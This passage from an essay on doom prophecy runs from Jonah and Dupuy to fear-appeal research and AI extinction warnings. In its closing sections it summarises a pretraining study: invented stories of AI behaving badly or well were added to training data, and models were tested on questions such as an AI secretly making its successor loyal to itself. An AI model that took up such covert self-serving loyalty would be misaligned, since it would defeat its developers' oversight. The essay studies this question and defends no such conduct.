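Such a number always exists if $R$ is continuous, which means that a small change in the announcement never makes the true probability jump. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the true and announced probabilities, $R(a) - a$, can't be negative when she announces 0 or positive when she announces 1. The gap also changes continuously, so it must equal zero for some announcement from 0 to 1. Forecasts of several quantities at once need a more advanced theorem, but the idea is the same.

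Suppose a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening if nobody takes it seriously, and people take more care the higher the probability *a* they hear, so that the actual probability is $R(a) = 0.5 - 0.4a$. The warning is accurate when $R(a) = a$, which gives $1.4a = 0.5$, or *a* of about 0.36.

| Announced probability | True probability after people react |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 |
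| 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

Only a forecast of 0.36 is accurate, but a forecast of 0.9 is better for the people at risk. It leaves them with a 14 per cent chance of disaster, which is less than half the risk under the accurate forecast, though it exaggerates the danger more than sixfold. The forecaster in this example has to choose between being right and doing the most good, and somebody who admires Jonas's alarmists will be tempted to exaggerate.

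The proof shows that an accurate forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe her. If the same public trusted her half as much, so that $R(a) = 0.5 - 0.2a$, the accurate announcement would be about 0.42. In the first example, she could find the accurate forecast by trial and error: announce 0.5, learn that the risk had become 0.3, announce that, learn that it had become 0.38, and continue until the numbers settled at about 0.36. Nobody can do this with human extinction because no one would be left to record the result.

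There may also be no accurate forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved model of an economy there may be none, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. But Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating predictions have at least one accurate alternative.

### No true announcement for Jonah

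Jonah announced that Nineveh would certainly fall, and it survived. Suppose that if he had kept quiet, or announced that all was well, the Ninevites would have carried on as before and the city would have fallen. Then neither of the two certain announcements available to him was true. A rumour about a sound bank works the other way round:

| Case | Someone announces disaster | Someone announces safety |
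|---|---|---|
| Nineveh | The people reform and the city survives | The people carry on and the city falls |
| A sound bank | Depositors panic and the bank fails | Depositors stay calm and the bank survives |
| An asteroid that nobody can deflect | It hits | It hits |

The announcements of disaster and of safety both turn out false at Nineveh and true at the bank. A fatalist thinks every disaster is like the asteroid, which hits no matter what anyone announces.

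Jonah could escape the problem by announcing a probability of destruction. If the Ninevites' chance of repenting equalled the probability he announced, a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct, but the city would have only an even chance of surviving.

Suppose instead that they repent whenever he puts the chance of destruction above 50 per cent and otherwise ignore him. Their reaction then jumps at 50 per cent, so the 1954 proofs don't apply, and every figure he could announce is wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can still achieve a kind of accuracy by choosing her forecasts partly at random, however abruptly people react. A prophet visiting many such cities could toss a coin before each visit to decide whether to announce 49 or 51 per cent. About half the cities would fall, and his forecasts, rounded to the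 nearest ten per cent, would match that rate. But he could have saved every city by always announcing 51 per cent.

Perdomo similarly argues that forecasters should consider what their predictions bring about, as well as whether they are accurate. He proves that forecasts can pass strict tests of accuracy while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. His method for making accurate forecasts learns from many past predictions and outcomes, so it can't help forecast human extinction either.

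### How a conditional warning avoids the puzzle

Suppose that the first example concerns a dangerous project. Disaster has a 50 per cent chance if companies carry on and no chance if they stop, and when the forecaster announces a probability of *a*, the chance that they carry on falls to $1 - 0.8a$. The overall probability is

$$R(a) = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.8a) = 0.5 - 0.4a$$

which is the same as before. An announcement of 0.9 leaves a 28 per cent chance that the companies carry on, and half of that is 14 per cent. The overall probability depends on what the forecaster announces, because it includes the companies' reaction. But the statement "if the companies carry on, there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster" is accurate however they react, so a forecaster who makes it doesn't have to choose between accuracy and prevention.

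Someone who gives a conditional warning claims that disaster would follow, or would probably follow, if people carried on. She can be right or wrong about this even if they stop. If the companies stop, that alone doesn't make the warning true, or "if you carry on, the moon will fall" would be just as true. Jonah's announcement could also have been true even though the disaster never happened, if Chisholm is right that it had an unstated condition.

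Reactions to a warning can still change the conditional probability. Companies that have heard the warning might carry on more carefully, which would lower the risk of carrying on, or they might hurry to finish before a ban, which would raise it. But these effects are usually smaller than the difference in risk between carrying on and stopping.

Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes several possible paths for global warming, depending on the policies governments adopt. If it had to publish a single figure, it would also have to forecast what governments would do, including how they would respond to the figure.

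The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy agrees that heeding a warning of this kind never falsifies it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy writes that someone who announces a catastrophe to avert it isn't strictly making a prediction, because she describes only what would have happened without preventive measures. He compares these announcements to radio traffic reports, which steer drivers away from the busiest roads. But he thinks the conditional form that makes these warnings accurate also keeps them from moving people. When he wrote, climate scientists had been giving conditional warnings for more than 25 years, and he thought they had been "crying out in the wilderness".

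### Noah mourns tomorrow's dead

Dupuy illustrates his alternative with a parable by Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons. In an essay published in English by e-flux as *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, Anders argued that people now had to imagine and anticipate an apocalypse followed by nothing, so that they could prevent it. In Daniel and 4 Ezra, by contrast, a better world follows the end.

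In the parable, Noah is tired of warning people who never listen about a flood that never comes. He goes into the city in sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or a wife may wear. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that many people have, and that they are the dead. They find this funny and ask when it happened. "Tomorrow," he says. He explains that by the day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been, and nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn them today. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and goes to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false". Later a roofer joins them, because it is raining over the mountains.

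Dupuy believes that Noah's trick works because it makes the disaster real to people who had treated it as a mere possibility. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can know that a disaster is coming without believing it, and they act on what they believe.
2. They usually picture the future as a tree, in which some branches lead to disaster and others avoid it.
3. Because some branch always avoids the disaster, they feel that they may be on that branch whatever they do, and don't take the danger seriously.
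4. So to take it seriously, they have to think of the disaster as part of a future that is already fixed.
5. Once they do, they will act to keep it from happening.

For the first step, he cites Primo Levi's account of European Jews who refused to believe in industrial murder even on the platform at Auschwitz. Simmons (2016), in *Reasoning the Disaster*, adds that Dupuy starts from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who was surprised by how easily the First World War became real when it broke out. Simmons writes that before a catastrophe, people know it is possible but do not believe it will happen, and that afterwards they treat it as having always been possible.

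This is good evidence for the first step, but it doesn't show that thinking in branches is to blame. People often take precautions against disasters they consider only possible. Homeowners insure houses they expect never to burn down, and governments have spent fortunes preparing for wars that never happened. Dupuy also has to explain why a warning with no visible escape wouldn't lead people to give up, as the Judeans did when they told Jeremiah it was "hopeless".

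The parable supports Dupuy less than it seems to. An ark saves the people on board but does not stop the flood, and the roofer comes because he can see the rain. Noah tells the crowd that nobody will be alive to remember the dead, and the carpenter and roofer can prove him wrong about that. So they treat the flood as certain and their own deaths as avoidable, like the residents of Jerusalem whom Jeremiah advised to go over to the Babylonians.

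### Projected time

Dupuy calls the ordinary view of time, in which the future branches, "occurring time." He proposes an alternative, "projected time," which forms a loop. People imagine themselves after the disaster, looking back on it as something that will have happened. That future shapes what they do now, and what they do now brings it about. In occurring time, a disaster that people prevent is still something that could have happened. But in projected time, an event that is in neither the past nor the future is impossible, so Dupuy accepts that the usual idea of prevention makes no sense there.

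If the disaster is part of a fixed future, nobody can avert it, but if the people who foresee it do avert it, it was never part of the future. Dupuy recognizes this problem and treats it as Jonah's. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, interprets projected time partly as an attempt to let a prophet like Jonah avert a disaster without becoming a false prophet. Dupuy's main book on the subject was published in French in 2002 and translated in 2023 as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. According to a review of the book, *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, one chapter is subtitled "Jonah vs. Jonas". Jonah resented being wrong, whereas Jonas thought that being wrong could be a merit.

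*Diabolical Diagramming* reconstructs one of Dupuy's solutions. The doomsayer fixes a moment after the disaster, rather than the disaster itself, and says that by then the disaster will necessarily have happened. On Monday, for example, he might say that by Friday the dam will necessarily have burst. If the dam is still standing on Friday, the statement becomes false from then on. But Dupuy holds that it was still true on Monday, because the truth of a statement about necessity depends on when someone makes it.

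This removes the contradiction but makes the prediction much weaker. Most listeners would say the doomsayer was already wrong on Monday. If a statement can be true on Monday whether or not the dam will burst by Friday, its truth gives listeners no reason to leave the valley.

Dupuy's second solution comes from his work on nuclear deterrence, which Bryar reviews in *MAD Thinking*. Nuclear powers try to prevent war by threatening to retaliate. Dupuy argues that a rational leader whose country had already been hit would gain nothing by retaliating, so the threat isn't credible. He also argues that deterrence has to work perfectly, but that if it does, nobody ever sees the threat carried out and it stops deterring. He thinks it has worked since 1945 because leaders treated a nuclear war as their fate. But if war were simply fixed, avoiding it would remove it from the future that was supposed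 to frighten them. He concludes that the future is necessary but indeterminate. It includes both the war and its absence until one of them happens, and whichever happens then turns out to have been necessary all along. He therefore thinks people need to picture a future terrible enough to repel them and believable enough to make them prevent it, "barring an accident".

This resembles the fixed point in Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's proofs, since both involve a forecast that stays true after people react to it. In the worked example, that forecast is a 36 per cent probability, which is also neither certain disaster nor certain safety. Dupuy would reject the comparison because he denies that the disaster and its absence are alternatives. But his practical advice is easy to state as a conditional warning that nuclear war will happen if someone makes a serious mistake.

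*Diabolical Diagramming* also sets out a simplified version of the theory in which the disaster will certainly come one day but has no date, and people can keep postponing it. This version is closer to the thinking of the Seventh-day Adventists who tried to delay the events they expected before Christ's return. Dupuy also sets a condition, writing that fate may forget about us for a very long time, "so long as one does not recklessly tempt fate".

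Game theorists have developed a more precise relative of his idea. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if he foresaw that you would take that box and leave a second one. Game theorists usually treat his prediction as fixed, whatever you choose. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* instead assumes that if you had chosen differently, he would have predicted differently, although your choice doesn't cause his prediction. According to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), this approach gives exactly one solution for games in which players move in turn, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between outcomes. When the players choose at the same time, there is at most one solution, and some games have none. So such circular reasoning can be consistent, but there may not always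 be a future that people could foresee and still bring about. Jonah's case, with its two certain announcements, is a simple example.

### Discouragement, honesty and coordination

An audience that believes in a fixed disaster may decide to do nothing. Dupuy worries about this, which is one of his reasons for refusing to treat the future disaster as fixed. Declerck and Macraigne report in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* that he has also criticized the French "collapsologists" Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who expect industrial civilization to collapse, for closing off the future. He therefore wants the disaster to seem certain enough to frighten people but not so certain that they give up. His metaphysics can't settle whether any message can do this reliably, because that depends on how audiences respond to hopeless and hopeful messages.

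One objection is that the doomsayer is dishonest, because he has to announce as fixed something that he hopes and expects to prevent. Dupuy asks only that projected time be consistent and "not true, but useful". He compares adopting it to choosing a system of geometry, a choice the mathematician Henri Poincaré thought people should make for convenience. But a doomsayer who tells the public that the world will end is making a claim about the world, and his listeners will take it as one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), which studies how to reward experts for their forecasts, adopts the opposite principle, that experts should not use predictions to manipulate the world. By that standard, the forecaster who announces 0.9 to bring the risk down to 0.14 acts wrongly, even if everybody is safer as a result.

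Exaggeration may also stop working once people notice it. If they learn that a forecaster routinely inflates her figures, they will discount them, and they may also discount a high figure she gives honestly. Dupuy has published his method in several books, so anybody who reads them knows that the announcement is a device. He could reply that he isn't asking prophets to deceive the public, because he wants everyone, including the prophet, to adopt projected time together. But then everyone knows that the fixed future is a useful assumption, and it is unclear why an assumption would frighten people more than a well-supported conditional warning.

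Dupuy says people must share an image of the future to coordinate their actions. *Diabolical Diagramming* objects that those who profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in, and that some of them may expect to escape the consequences. It retells the writer Douglas Rushkoff's story of being invited to advise five wealthy men on the future of technology. One was building an underground bunker, and they spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society collapsed. People who know that such men are among their opponents may find the idea of a shared future discouraging. The article favors the branching future that Dupuy rejected, in which the outcome is undecided and people without much power can fight over it.

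Dupuy's strongest point is that a warning with an easy way out is easy to ignore, but a conditional warning doesn't have to offer one. When Yudkowsky writes that everyone will die "if we go ahead", he rules out the possibility that people build superintelligence with present methods and get lucky. He is as certain about what would happen as Anders's Noah, without claiming to know what people will do. If certainty moves people, a speaker can be certain about the consequence without treating their decision as fixed. The speaker still has to believe the warning, and few experts are as sure as Yudkowsky.

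### AI warners who want to be wrong

*AI 2027* was written in the hope that the events in its scenario would not happen. It comes close to Noah's method by describing the future as if it had already happened, but unlike Noah in the parable, it also describes ways to avoid that future.

Others show the same hope by working to prevent what they warn about. Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and in the same announcement said that he was taking on a safety role at OpenAI's non-profit to reduce that risk. Yoshua Bengio has said that AI could make humanity extinct within a decade. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist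 alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that he is also developing a different kind of AI, designed from the start to be safe, and that he thinks his funding of about $30 million will pay for roughly 18 months of basic research.

This doesn't prove they are sincere, since alarm also helps raise money for safety research. But it sets them apart from Jonah, who did as little as he could and then sat outside the city to see what would happen to it.

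A person who warns of AI extinction and hopes to be wrong could be hoping for either of two outcomes. The dangerous system might never be built, perhaps because of the warning, or somebody might build it and find that it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably be glad of either, but only the second would show that their warning was mistaken. Jonas's praise for the alarmists applies only to the first.

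Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years shows why the worked example matters for AI. Within days of its publication, members of Congress were asking for new rules. If those rules reduce the risk, his figure could mean the chance before anybody reacted or the chance after allowing for the reaction. He probably didn't mean to distinguish the two. One person's estimate is unlikely to change the risk much, but many together may, in which case differences between estimates from different years partly reflect how people reacted to the earlier ones.

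The reaction to a warning may also increase the risk. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* includes a model in which the true probability moves towards whatever the expert announces. Suppose the risk is one in three without an announcement, and an announcement moves it four-tenths of the way towards the announced figure. A forecaster who announces 0.9 to frighten people into action raises the risk to 0.56. Something like this could happen with AI if fear of extinction mainly persuades more people to start AI companies, as it helped to persuade the founders of OpenAI. Exaggerating the risk in the hope of preventing extinction would then make extinction more likely.

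## What hopeless and hopeful warnings do to their audience

Dupuy thinks people won't act on a disaster they regard as only possible, so a warning has to make it seem certain. Amodei thinks belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling, which would be true if hopeless people stopped trying. Both claims are about how audiences behave, so researchers can test them. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about health and more recently about climate change, but they have done much less work on AI.

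### Fear with something to do about it

Psychologists call a message that uses fear to persuade people a fear appeal. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a message that emphasizes the harm people will suffer if they don't follow its advice. A fear appeal is therefore a conditional warning, and it usually comes with a remedy, such as getting vaccinated or giving up smoking.

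The best-known theory of how these messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, a person who feels threatened asks whether the recommended action would remove the danger (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If she answers yes to both, she deals with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise she deals with her fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages against heavy drinking, describes these two responses as danger control and fear control.

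Applied to AI, the model predicts that a reader who fears extinction will campaign for a treaty only if she believes that it would work and that she can help bring it about. A fatalistic statement denies that a treaty would work. In the strongest version of the theory, a frightening message without reassurance leaves people less willing to act than if they had heard nothing.

Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, with 27,372 participants in all, to measure how frightening messages affect attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The overall effect (*d*) was 0.29, meaning the average score of the first group was 0.29 standard deviations higher. A typical person who saw the frightening message therefore scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

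| Type of message | Effect (*d*) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 248 |
| With a statement that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |

Reassurance roughly doubled the effect of fear appeals, but those without it still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired. Results vary widely between individual experiments. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 study, the threat had no effect without strong reassurance (-0.01) and a large one with it (0.81). In a 1987 study by Wurtele and Maddux, with only 40 women in each comparison, the threat had its largest effect (1.42) when the message contained no reassurance.

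The same analysis is evidence against the claim that only certain doom moves people. In a 1984 study by Siero and colleagues, some women read that one woman in fourteen would develop breast cancer and that they ran that risk too. That risk is far from certain, but the message changed behaviour more than a milder one (0.24), and the difference remained more than two weeks later. Very frightening messages also worked no better than moderately frightening ones (-0.05, from 21 samples). But a message can be more frightening without being more certain, and Tannenbaum and colleagues didn't compare certain disasters with probable ones.

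### Few people have tested hopelessness

A message that leaves out reassurance isn't hopeless. People who read about the dangers of tetanus may already know there is a vaccine, just as the Ninevites knew how to repent without Jonah telling them. To test whether hopeless messages paralyse people, researchers would have to tell participants that the remedy doesn't work.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguished messages that omit reassurance from messages that cast doubt on the recommended action. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and found that fear appeals worked better if they included a statement that the action was effective. Telling people that they were capable of doing it made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers because the leading theories hold that a message needs both.

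Only 17 of the 158 comparisons used messages that cast doubt on whether the action works, and their effect was not clearly different from that of messages that didn't mention this. Ten comparisons, with 575 participants, used messages that cast doubt on people's own ability to take the action, and those results were also inconclusive. Bigsby and Albarracín suspect that researchers avoid such messages because they think it unethical to persuade people that they can't protect themselves. The messages were also far milder than "everyone will die whatever you do". One told women that breast self-examination was a less effective way of detecting cancer.

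Research on fear appeals shows that frightening messages work better when they offer hope, but it has hardly tested whether hopeless messages do harm. In a smaller analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín, covering 19 comparisons with 2,166 participants, frightening messages that said the remedy worked did much better (an effect size of 0.79) than ones that left this out or cast doubt on it. This does not independently confirm Tannenbaum and colleagues' result, because the two analyses share an author and many of the same experiments.

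Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes opponents who think these appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Many studies also ask people what they intend to do but never check whether they do it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, the frightening version of a flipchart persuaded no more people to have a tetanus vaccination.

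These results are also hard to apply to AI. Four-fifths of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health, where people can usually protect themselves on their own. Individuals can't protect themselves from superintelligence that way, and a reader who wants a treaty depends on governments to sign it. The environment is a closer parallel because no individual can protect it alone, and the average effect of fear appeals on that topic was close to zero (11 comparisons, 2,228 participants).

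### Sharing a warning and working on the problem

The largest experiment on climate messages measured separately whether people passed on a warning and whether they acted on it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries, mostly online. They randomly assigned each person to one of eleven short interventions or to a control, a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions.

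Afterwards the participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for certain numbers, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

Of the eleven messages, the doom message raised people's willingness to share the most, by 12.1 per cent over the control. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate. Neither the sharing result nor the tree-planting result is enough on its own to judge whether doom works or paralyses people.

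Vlasceanu and colleagues consider learned helplessness as an explanation for the drop in tree planting. After reading how bad things are, people may decide that planting a few trees is futile. But three other interventions also reduced planting, including an appeal to work together and a letter in which participants told a child, who would read it in the future, what they were doing for the climate. Neither sounds hopeless, and the letter increased support for climate policies more than any other intervention. These were also among the most time-consuming interventions, so participants may have wanted to finish the survey. Some of the declines remained after the researchers adjusted for time, but the experiment can't show that despair caused the drop.

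The drop in policy support among doubters is more worrying for people who warn about AI. Belief in climate change averaged about 86 out of 100 in this sample, so the doubters were a minority. Extinction by AI is a newer and more disputed idea, so a larger share of its audience may start as doubters.

Expert judgment can't settle which message works best either. Vlasceanu and colleagues report a linked study in which neither academics nor the public could predict the effects on tree planting better than a simple rule such as "no intervention will make any difference". *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of many strategies, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although major environmental organizations promote the method. These results are also a reason to be cautious about Dupuy's and Amodei's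 intuitions about audiences.

### People who already expect the end

Many people already believe that the world will end soon. Billet and three other psychologists surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, and nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime, Beech reports in *1 in 3 think apocalypse will happen in their lifetime*. If expecting the end made people give up, no warning could move a large part of the public to act.

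Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, separated five parts of beliefs about the end of the world: how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural power will, how much control the believer has, and whether what follows will be good or bad. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* notes that earlier studies had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near.

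People who thought that humans would cause the end of the world saw global risks as more serious. People who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action against those risks. This resembles the difference between Lueken's followers and the dispensationalists, who thought that God had already fixed the end. AI extinction warnings describe a disaster that people would cause, so these results suggest that belief in them is associated with concern rather than resignation.

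Billet told DW that people who think their actions matter, and that a utopia will follow the end of the world, can tolerate threats that distress others. This tolerance may help them keep working on a frightening problem, but it may also help them accept the danger, much as Miller thought Puritan sermons eased their listeners' guilt.

A survey like this can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. People who already worry about climate change or nuclear war may conclude from that worry that humans will end the world. The same limit applies to Billet's remark, in UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. He may be right, but researchers would have to follow young people over time or vary what they hear to show it.

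### Experiments on AI warnings

The best-known experiments on AI warnings test a different claim, made by critics such as Whittaker and Zuboff, that talk of a machine takeover distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or benefits.

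The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants still worried more about these present harms than about catastrophe. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi, who works there, as saying that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to Hoes's description of extinction warnings as "sci-fi doom", but notes that any bias she had would have worked against the result she found.

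This is good evidence about what individual readers worry about after seeing a few headlines. The critics' larger complaint could still be right, because lawmakers have limited time and might neglect present harms even while the public worries about both those harms and extinction.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that extinction warnings have failed to produce a lasting public movement. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how extinction relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They work for organizations that run or advise campaigns, so they know the practical problem well but also have a stake in how campaigners solve it. Their advice fits Hoes and Gilardi's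 finding that people worry more about present harms. But people persuaded to worry about jobs won't necessarily support a ban on superintelligence.

Neither of these studies compares a hopeless AI warning with one that offers a way out, or a warning of certain disaster with one of possible disaster, so they don't show whether "everyone will die" moves people more than "there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone will die", or whether either makes people give up. *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project that began in May 2025, is intended to test messages about extinction risks, including AI, and describes the existing research as sparse.

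Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe the same danger to everyone but vary how likely they say it is, whether anything can prevent it and who would have to act. They should measure something that takes effort, such as writing to a member of Congress, because the climate experiment shows that counting only what people are willing to share can be misleading.

### Warnings that train the machines

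Unlike warnings about floods or cancer, AI warnings have a second audience, the AI models themselves. Companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by first training them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. After this stage, called pretraining, engineers shape the model into a helpful assistant in a stage called post-training. The pretraining text includes films, novels, news stories and research papers in which AI deceives people and takes over. Some researchers worry that a model trained on it will learn that this is how an AI behaves. The AI researcher Alex Turner calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

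In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, varying the text about AI in the training data. The ordinary version learned from 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text and another 50 billion of more carefully chosen text. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove most of the text about AI, as well as hostile descriptions of intelligent machines and other non-human characters. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

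Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers, one aligned and one misaligned. Another AI model wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In the question based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues had written documents to match one set of questions. They held back another set, drawn from textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

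| Version of the model | Misaligned answers, matched questions | Misaligned answers, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. A model answering at random would give misaligned answers 50 per cent of the time, so the ordinary version was already close to guessing, and the stories moved it closer. After identical post-training, the version trained on these stories gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. However, when they added the stories only towards the end of pretraining,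 the increase in misaligned answers persisted after post-training.

The stories of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-back questions. The effect also lasted through post-training. The version trained on these stories then gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version.

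These results are far from showing that extinction warnings make AI dangerous. The models only chose between two written answers, which is much easier than carrying out a deception, something models of this size can't do reliably. The companies' own models are far larger and go through much more post-training. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

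The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of warnings. The filter removed most discussion of AI, positive or negative, so the drop from 45 to 31 per cent can't be attributed to predictions of extinction alone. The added stories describe what particular AI systems did. Tice and colleagues didn't compare flat predictions with conditional warnings, so their results don't show whether a model trained on "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would behave differently from one trained on "AI will kill everyone".

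Gloomy text may lead a discouraged reader to give up, whereas a language model trained on it may reproduce the behaviour it describes. A hopeful warning could help both, by giving the reader something to do and the model a better example. Many of the stories of good behaviour added to the training data also mention the danger, because the AI in them considers the harmful choice and then rejects it. The version trained on these stories did much better than the version trained on data from which the researchers had removed most text about AI.

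Even if the worry about self-fulfilling misalignment is justified, it is a weak reason to stop warning about AI, because developers can add examples of good behaviour to the training data, even late in training. When Tice and colleagues added such stories only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, the finished model gave misaligned answers 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when they added them throughout. Adding the stories lowered the models' average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

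## How to judge a warning when the disaster has not come

Researchers can measure how a warning affects people without knowing whether it is true. People who hear it usually have to decide whether to believe the speaker before the disaster is due, and if it never comes, they may still not know whether he was right. The Hebrew Bible contains several conflicting tests for prophets.

### When is a prophet false?

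In Deuteronomy, Moses tells the Israelites how to recognize a message that God did not send. If a prophet speaks in God's name and what he says does not come true, God did not speak it, and they should not fear that prophet (18:21–22). The penalty for inventing a message is death (18:20).

This test works only afterwards, when it is too late to leave the city, and Jonah would fail it.

Jeremiah proposes a different test in an argument with the prophet Hananiah. Jeremiah was wearing a yoke around Jerusalem to show that Judah should submit to Babylon. Hananiah announced that God would break Babylon's power within two years. Jeremiah replied that the prophets before them had foretold war, disaster and plague, and that people can recognize a prophet of peace as God's messenger only when the peace arrives (28:8–9). So the prophet with the comforting message has the burden of proof. Micah, an eighth-century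 BCE prophet, gives another reason for suspicion when he complains of prophets who announce peace to anyone who feeds them (Micah 3:5).

Micah's prophecy also comes up at Jeremiah's trial for threatening the temple. Some elders recall that Micah had told Jerusalem it would become a heap of ruins, and had attached no condition (Micah 3:12). Instead of killing him, King Hezekiah feared God and pleaded for mercy, and God relented (Jeremiah 26:17–19). By Deuteronomy's test, Micah's oracle had been false for about a century. The elders treat it as a warning that worked, and as a reason to spare Jeremiah.

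The elders assume that Hezekiah pleaded because of Micah. The account of his reign in 2 Kings never mentions Micah. It says Hezekiah prayed when an Assyrian army threatened the city (19:14–19), which would have frightened him without any prophet. The elders may still be right, but the fact that a disaster didn't follow a warning is weak evidence that the warning prevented it.

### Maimonides' rule

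The twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and jurist Maimonides gave a rule for such cases in *Foundations of the Torah* (10:4), which OU Torah's *43. Prophecies Always Come to Pass* paraphrases. If a prophet foretells a death, a famine or a war and it does not happen, this should not discredit him, because God is merciful and the people may have repented, as they did at Nineveh. But if a prophet promises something good and it does not happen, he is certainly a false prophet, because God does not take back a good decree.

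The essay *testing prophecy* concludes that nobody can refute a prophecy of disaster, so people can test a prophet only by his promises.

The rule is hard to reconcile with Jeremiah's lesson of the potter, in which God may also reconsider a promised good. Maimonides allowed one exception. Before the first temple fell, God promised that the righteous would not die with the wicked, and then withdrew the promise. Sefaria's *Even Ha'azel on Mishneh Torah, Foundations of the Torah.10.4*, a commentary on the passage, asks why, given this exception, a broken promise should prove a prophet false. It answers that Ezekiel reported the promise and its withdrawal together, so the people never had a promise that God later broke.

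By this rule, people should judge Amodei by his prediction that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, which anyone can check by 2036. But he could be right about medicine and wrong about extinction, so a listener who wants to know about the threat needs some way to test it.

### What survival can show

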